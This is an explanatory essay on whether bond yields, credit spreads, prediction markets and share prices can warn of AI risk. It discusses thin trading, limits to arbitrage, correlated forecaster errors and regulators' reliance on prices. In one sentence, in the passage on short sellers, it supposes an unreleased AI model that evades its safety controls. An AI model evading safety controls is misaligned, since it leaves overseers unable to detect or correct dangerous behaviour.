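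Those numbers are small for a single release, but over all 30 releases the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points, so it must have been at least 2.93% to begin with. At that rate, the chance of extinction or limitless abundance within 30 years would have been about 59%. It is hard to believe that investors thought this in late 2022, when the entire 30-year real rate was 1.6%. A total fall of 1.47 points in expected growth is also hard to believe, because forecasters were growing more optimistic about AI over the same period. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the estimates surprisingly large.

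Comparing ordinary and inflation-protected bonds provides another way to check whether extreme outcomes explained all of the price changes. Extinction would make both kinds worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same proportion. Among long-term bonds, ordinary ones gained more, so something else must have changed as well, possibly expected inflation.

A more plausible explanation is that AI makes some people richer and others poorer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Suppose people who live on their wages expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year because of AI, instead of growing by 2%. Under the formula, with impatience at 1% and the dislike of unequal consumption at 1, they would accept a real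 rate of 0% instead of 3%. If these are the people who buy safe bonds, yields fall even though the economy is booming.

Chow and colleagues argued that inequality would not matter much, because the rich have the most influence on prices and would want to borrow against their future wealth. Whether this argument holds depends partly on how freely the winners from AI can borrow, and economists disagree on how to model this. An earlier model by Maresca produced interest rates as high as 16%. Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities."

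Wealthy people save a larger share of their income. If good news about AI makes them richer, they may put some of the gains into safe bonds, which would lower yields even if no one expected to become poorer.

Another possibility is that AI makes government debt safer, because faster growth would bring in more tax revenue. There is little evidence for this. If investors had become less worried about an American default, the cost of insuring the government's debt should have fallen around the releases, but the price of five-year credit default swaps showed no clear pattern.

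A few worried buyers might move the price of insuring Oracle's debt, but the bond market is so large and heavily traded that they could not easily have caused these movements. Investors seem to care about new AI models, at least closed ones. But Andrews and Farboodi accept that they cannot tell from their data which belief caused the reaction.

Yields can fall even while investors grow more afraid of extinction. Suppose a new AI model raises the perceived yearly chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which adds ten basis points to the real interest rate. If the same model also leads savers to expect their own consumption to grow 0.2 percentage points more slowly, that subtracts 20 basis points. Yields then fall by ten basis points, and an outsider can't distinguish this from a fall caused by investors becoming slightly less worried that AI would kill them.

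## How thin trading, shared beliefs and regulators' use of prices weaken the signal

Many of the prices most directly tied to AI, such as the cost of insuring one data-center builder's debt, come from markets far smaller than the government bond market. A market is thin if it has so few traders or trades that one buyer's needs can move the price. Prices in a busier market can still be misleading if traders share a mistaken belief or expect a regulator to respond to the price itself.

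### One large buyer

Suppose a credit default swap on a data-center builder costs 100 basis points a year, and each extra 10 basis points persuades sellers to offer another $100 million of protection. A bank that has reached its own limit on lending to the builder wants $500 million of protection, so it has to pay 150 basis points. If lenders would recover 40% of what they are owed in a default, the implied chance of default rises from 1.7% to 2.5% a year, although nobody has learned anything new about the builder. If each extra 10 basis points attracted $1 billion instead, the same purchase would add only 5 basis points. Banks that lend to Oracle's data-center projects may have raised the price of swaps on Oracle in this way.

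Better-informed traders should correct the mistake, but only if they have enough money to wait for the spread to fall back. A hedge fund that knows the builder is sound, for example, can sell protection at 150 basis points and profit when the spread falls.

Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, show how a trader can lose money on a trade that is certain to profit eventually. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive. In their example, a contract to deliver German government bonds sells for 240,000 marks in London and an identical one for 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt will make 5,000 marks once the prices meet. Before they do, the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000, and the exchange there immediately demands 5,000 marks from the trader. A trader who cannot raise the money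 has to close the trade at a loss, even though holding it would have earned the profit.

The problem is worse for professionals, who mostly invest other people's money. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, an asset is worth 1. Pessimistic sellers would push its price down to 0.70, but specialist funds spend 0.20 on it and hold the price at 0.90. Then the sellers become more pessimistic, which would lower the price to 0.80 if the funds still had 0.20 to invest. But the funds have lost money, and their clients, who cannot tell bad luck from bad judgment, withdraw another 20 cents for every dollar lost. This leaves the funds with about 0.164, and the price falls to 0.764.

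Anyone who buys at that price will earn 31% when the price recovers, compared with 11% for someone who bought at 0.90, yet the funds are selling part of their holdings. Without the funds the price would be even lower, at 0.60, but they help least when the price is most wrong. Shleifer and Vishny accept that funds can hold on through moderate losses, especially if they have long track records or contracts that stop clients from leaving quickly.

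A fund that expects an AI disaster within ten years would have a harder time than the funds in the model. It might pay for protection every year and receive nothing back, and its clients would have no date by which to judge whether the fund was wrong.

### When pessimists cannot sell

Thin trading can also keep pessimists' views out of the price. Someone who thinks a share is too expensive has to borrow it to sell it short, and borrowing may be costly or impossible. In 1977 the economist Edward Miller argued that prices reflect the views of the optimists when short selling is restricted.

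Suppose ten investors each want at most one share in an AI company, and only three shares exist. The investors value a share at $55, $65, $75 and so on up to $145, an average of $100. The three most optimistic investors buy the shares, and the other seven can only stay out. The price settles between $115, the most the fourth most optimistic investor would pay, and $125, the lowest value among the three buyers.

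Now suppose news about the company's models makes everyone less certain, and their estimates spread out to between $10 and $190, in steps of $20. The average is still $100, but the price rises to between $130 and $150. An outsider would mistake the rise for good news, when investors only disagree more than before.

Pessimists cannot easily sell OpenAI's unlisted shares short, and investors who buy into the company privately are likely to be optimists. A stock market listing would make short selling easier if enough shareholders were willing to lend their shares.

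Short sellers can sometimes get around these limits by publishing what they know. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, by Ljungqvist and Qian, describes small traders who spent heavily on investigating overvalued companies and then revealed their evidence. Once other investors believed them, the price fell, and the small traders made money without moving the market themselves. This strategy depends on finding evidence that other investors can check. An outsider could photograph an empty data center, but would find it much harder to get proof that an unreleased model evades its safety controls.

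### Prediction markets on AI

Prediction markets seem to price risk more directly. A typical contract pays $1 if a named event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%.

These markets have grown quickly. Radde's *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) reports that monthly trading on the two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, mostly because of sports. In one week that September, traders exchanged $19.46 billion of contracts, 80.5% of it on Kalshi (ReadWrite, *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B*, 2026). Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) cites an estimate by the investor a16z crypto that October's total exceeded the totals for 2024 and 2025 combined. The October figure is notional, which normally means that a contract counts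 as $1 even if the buyer paid five cents, so the money at risk was smaller.

Individual AI contracts can still be very thinly traded. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had attracted only $319,365 of trading by about early November 2026, or roughly $1 for every $390,000 that changed hands across all prediction markets in October. Traders thought a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion most likely. A "yes" contract on that range cost 68.3 cents and a "no" contract 37.3 cents. Only one of the two would pay $1, but buying both cost almost $1.06. Someone who put the chance anywhere between 62.7% and 68.3% could not expect to profit from buying either, so the price would never reflect small pieces of information.

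Kalshi has a contract on which company's model will lead the coding table of LiveBench, a public set of tests, on December 31, 2026. In August traders priced Anthropic's chance at nearly 60%, while a panel of eight put it at 35% and OpenAI's at 36.7%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Nobody had bid on DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu. A trader who trusted the panel could have bet against Anthropic and expected to make about 25 cents per contract. But the bet would have tied up the trader's money for four months, and the panel may have been wrong.

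In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) argued that the 6% figure carried weight because it reflected "actual dollars at risk." It did not say how many dollars, which matters a great deal. Since August, the news site PYMNTS and the trading company Crypto.com have offered a regulated prediction market on AI's effects on people and businesses (Webster, 2026, *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market*). More contracts will help only if enough people trade them. Even heavily traded contracts on company valuations and coding scores provide very little information about danger.

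### Why a large crowd can be worth two people

More traders improve a price mainly because their mistakes cancel out, as when one investor is too hopeful and another is too gloomy. This stops working when traders' beliefs are correlated, meaning that they err in the same direction because they rely on the same information or assumptions.

Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity. Each person's error has variance σ² (the average squared error), and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average combines *n* individual variances with *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms of size ρσ², all divided by *n*²:

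error variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As the crowd grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, but the first does not change. If ρ is 0.5, the variance can never fall below half of σ², however large the crowd, and two people with unrelated errors achieve the same half.

The table shows the typical error of the average if each person alone is typically wrong by 10 percentage points:

| Number of people | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
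|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.5 | 7.1 |

A market price gives more weight to the views of investors with more money, but no weighting can remove an error that all investors share.

Agreement also becomes misleading. If ρ is 0.9, people's estimates typically differ from the group's average by only about 3 points, so an outsider would see a confident consensus, but the average itself is typically wrong by 9.5. The AAA slices of the ABX index stayed close to 100 in early 2007 because most traders had the same hopes for house prices.

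Adding one independent evaluator can reduce error more than adding a million traders. Suppose each trader in a large crowd is typically wrong by 10 points and the traders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, so the crowd's average is typically wrong by 7.1 points. An outside evaluator is also typically wrong by 10 points, but the evaluator's errors are unrelated to the crowd's. Giving the crowd's estimate two-thirds of the weight and the evaluator's one-third reduces the typical error to 5.8 points, even though the evaluator is less accurate than the crowd.

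### What investors, lenders and insurers in AI share

Investors, lenders and insurers depend heavily on what developers report about themselves. If Anthropic misses a danger in one of its risk reports, a bondholder and an insurer who both read the report will probably miss it too.

They also use the same benchmarks. The Kalshi contract, for example, depends entirely on LiveBench's table. LiveBench regularly rewrites its questions so that models cannot memorize the answers, which makes its scores more trustworthy. But a trader who thinks the scores are a poor measure of ability still has to bet on them, because they decide who gets paid. The price therefore cannot correct a flaw in the benchmark.

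Deals among the same companies can make one opinion look like several. OpenAI accounts for about half of what Oracle's customers have contracted to pay, and it placed those orders because it expects to sell a great deal. A lender who treats Oracle's order book as independent evidence of demand for AI is therefore counting OpenAI's own hopeful forecast twice, since much of the order book depends on it.

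None of this gives a number for ρ, and nobody seems to have measured it for AI prices. Forecasts of AI progress provide the best available evidence that such errors are shared. In October 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasters included AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Some of the forecasts were Todd's own:

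| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
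| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 |

Nearly all the groups of forecasters expected too little. If their errors had been unrelated, the high and low guesses would have partly cancelled out, and the average would have been fairly good. Todd gives a likely common cause, which is that AI progress sped up in 2024 and it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last. Todd's early forecasts often fell between the slower and faster trends, and the faster one continued.

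The five rows are therefore closer to one mistake than to five. The forecasters also did well on some questions, and most correctly expected little effect on economic output or jobs by now. Some people erred in the other direction. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and so was *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. The correlation between errors was thus well below 1, but there were too few such optimists to raise the average forecast to the actual outcome.

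Investors read the same research as the forecasters on the panel and had the same reason to doubt that the faster pace would last, although they may take more care because they have more to lose. Investors who underestimate what AI can do could also underestimate how much damage it could cause, but Todd did not score any forecasts of harm.

### When traders expect the regulator to act

A company's share price can fail as a warning even if traders know everything about the company. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows that this can happen when a regulator uses the price to decide whether to help. Traders expect the help and pay more for the shares, so the price never falls low enough to prompt it.

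Suppose a regulator wants to help any bank whose shares would otherwise be worth less than $50, and its help adds $15 to their value. If traders expect the regulator to choose correctly, prices look like this:

| Value without help | Does the regulator help? | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | No | $60 |
| $55 | No | $55 |
| $45 | Yes | $60 |
| $40 | Yes | $55 |
| $30 | Yes | $45 |

A price of $55 could belong to a healthy bank or to a bank worth only $40 that traders expect the regulator to save. A regulator that sees only the price must treat both the same. If it helps neither, the weak bank's shares are worth $40, and if it helps both, the healthy bank's shares are worth $70. Either way, the two banks cannot both trade at $55, as they do in the table. Bond and colleagues found that when the regulator knows too little, no stable set of prices exists. They interpret this as a breakdown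 in trading, in which dealers refuse to quote prices because they would lose money.

Investors' hope of a rescue similarly held down Lehman's credit spread. Bond and colleagues also cite a study in which the price of weaker banks' debt rose after unexpectedly poor examination grades, presumably because investors expected supervisors to step in.

Traders may also stop looking for problems. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) argues that speculators have less reason to trade on what they know if the government will act on the price. A short seller might spend $1 million discovering that a bank is weak, then lose the expected profit because the fall in its share price triggers a rescue that pushes the price back up.

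### Automatic triggers

Haldane's market-based ratios had separated troubled banks from healthy ones in 2008, and in 2011 he proposed building them into banks' debt. Banks would issue bonds that turn into shares when the market value of the bank's existing shares falls below a set percentage of its assets. For example, a bank with $1,000 billion of assets might have a trigger at 5%. If its shares fell below $50 billion in value, $20 billion of the bonds would become shares, reducing the bank's debt by that amount. Further bonds would convert at lower triggers.

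A contract is attractive because it takes effect without anyone having to decide, so regulators can't wait, as they are often tempted to do. Haldane also expected bondholders to watch the bank more closely if they might soon become shareholders.

A fixed rule does not solve the problem that Bond and colleagues describe. Suppose a rule helps any bank whose share price is below $50, and help adds $15 to the value of a share. If traders expect help for a bank worth $40 a share without it, the price is $55, which is too high to trigger the rule. If they expect no help, the price is $40, which does trigger it. Neither expectation can be right, and the same contradiction affects every bank worth between $35 and $50. Raising the trigger to $65 would fix the rule for those banks but create the same contradiction for healthy banks worth between $50 and $65. Bond and colleagues prove that no rule based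 on one price can avoid this, and that the range of banks such a rule treats wrongly is at least as wide as the benefit of the help, here $15. A well-designed rule can at least prevent a breakdown in trading.

Haldane's bonds might do better than that example suggests. Haldane argued that converting them at close to the market price would not transfer value between groups of investors. Conversion might then raise the share price only a little, and the range of unavoidable mistakes could be narrow. But Haldane also hoped that conversion would restore confidence in the bank. The more it did so, the more the expected conversion would prop up the share price beforehand.

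A more practical worry is that someone could trigger conversion on purpose. A bondholder could sell the bank's shares short to push the price down, receive new shares when the bonds convert, and use them to replace the borrowed ones. This would be easiest in a thin market. Haldane suggested basing the trigger on the average share price over 30 days, which would make this manipulation slower and more expensive, and forbidding short sellers to repay with converted shares. But a 30-day average would hardly react to a bank run that lasts two days. None of the convertible bonds that banks had issued by early 2011 used a market trigger.

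### Ways to keep the warning

The most reliable remedy is for regulators to have good information of their own. In the earlier example, a regulator who sees a price of $55 only needs to know whether the bank is worth about $40 or about $55. If its own estimate is never wrong by more than $7, it can always tell. If the estimate can be wrong by $10, an estimate of $47 is consistent with either value. Market prices therefore make inspections more useful but cannot replace them, and governments are mistaken if they hope to use share prices to monitor AI companies they lack the power to inspect.

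Bond and colleagues consider several other remedies. A regulator with fairly good information can watch the prices of both shares and debt, since relying on shares alone can lead it to intervene too much and relying on debt alone too little. This works only if both trade in healthy markets. The regulator could also publish its own estimate, so traders know what it is likely to do. But companies might then be less open with its inspectors, which is a serious drawback where access depends on goodwill, as it does for Britain's AI Security Institute.

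A prediction market on whether the regulator will rescue a bank would help even a poorly informed regulator judge what the bank is worth without help. Suppose the bank's shares trade at $55 and a rescue would add $15 to their value. If a contract that pays $1 if the regulator rescues the bank costs 99 cents, the shares are worth about $40 without a rescue, but if it costs 1 cent, they are worth about $55. The rescue has to be public for the contract to pay out, and the contract needs enough trading to be informative, which many AI contracts lack.

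Regulators can also deliberately rely less on prices. In *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, Bond and Goldstein (2015) conclude that a government sometimes does best to commit to this, because prices are more informative when traders do not expect the government to follow them closely.

The problem disappears if intervention hurts investors. Suppose a regulator's action takes $15 off the value of shares worth less than $50, instead of adding $15. A company worth $49 then trades at $34 and one worth $51 trades at $51, so a weaker company always has a lower price. A government that might rescue data-center builders should therefore be wary of relying on their credit spreads, but one that might restrict dangerous AI models can more safely use developers' share prices.

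The threat of restrictions could even make AI developers' share prices more informative about danger. If investors see a 30% chance that a model will fail a government safety test, and the resulting ban would cut its developer's value by 20%, they should mark the shares down by 6%. This works only if the government tests models whether or not share prices fall. If it waited for a fall before testing, investors who expected no test would have no reason to sell.
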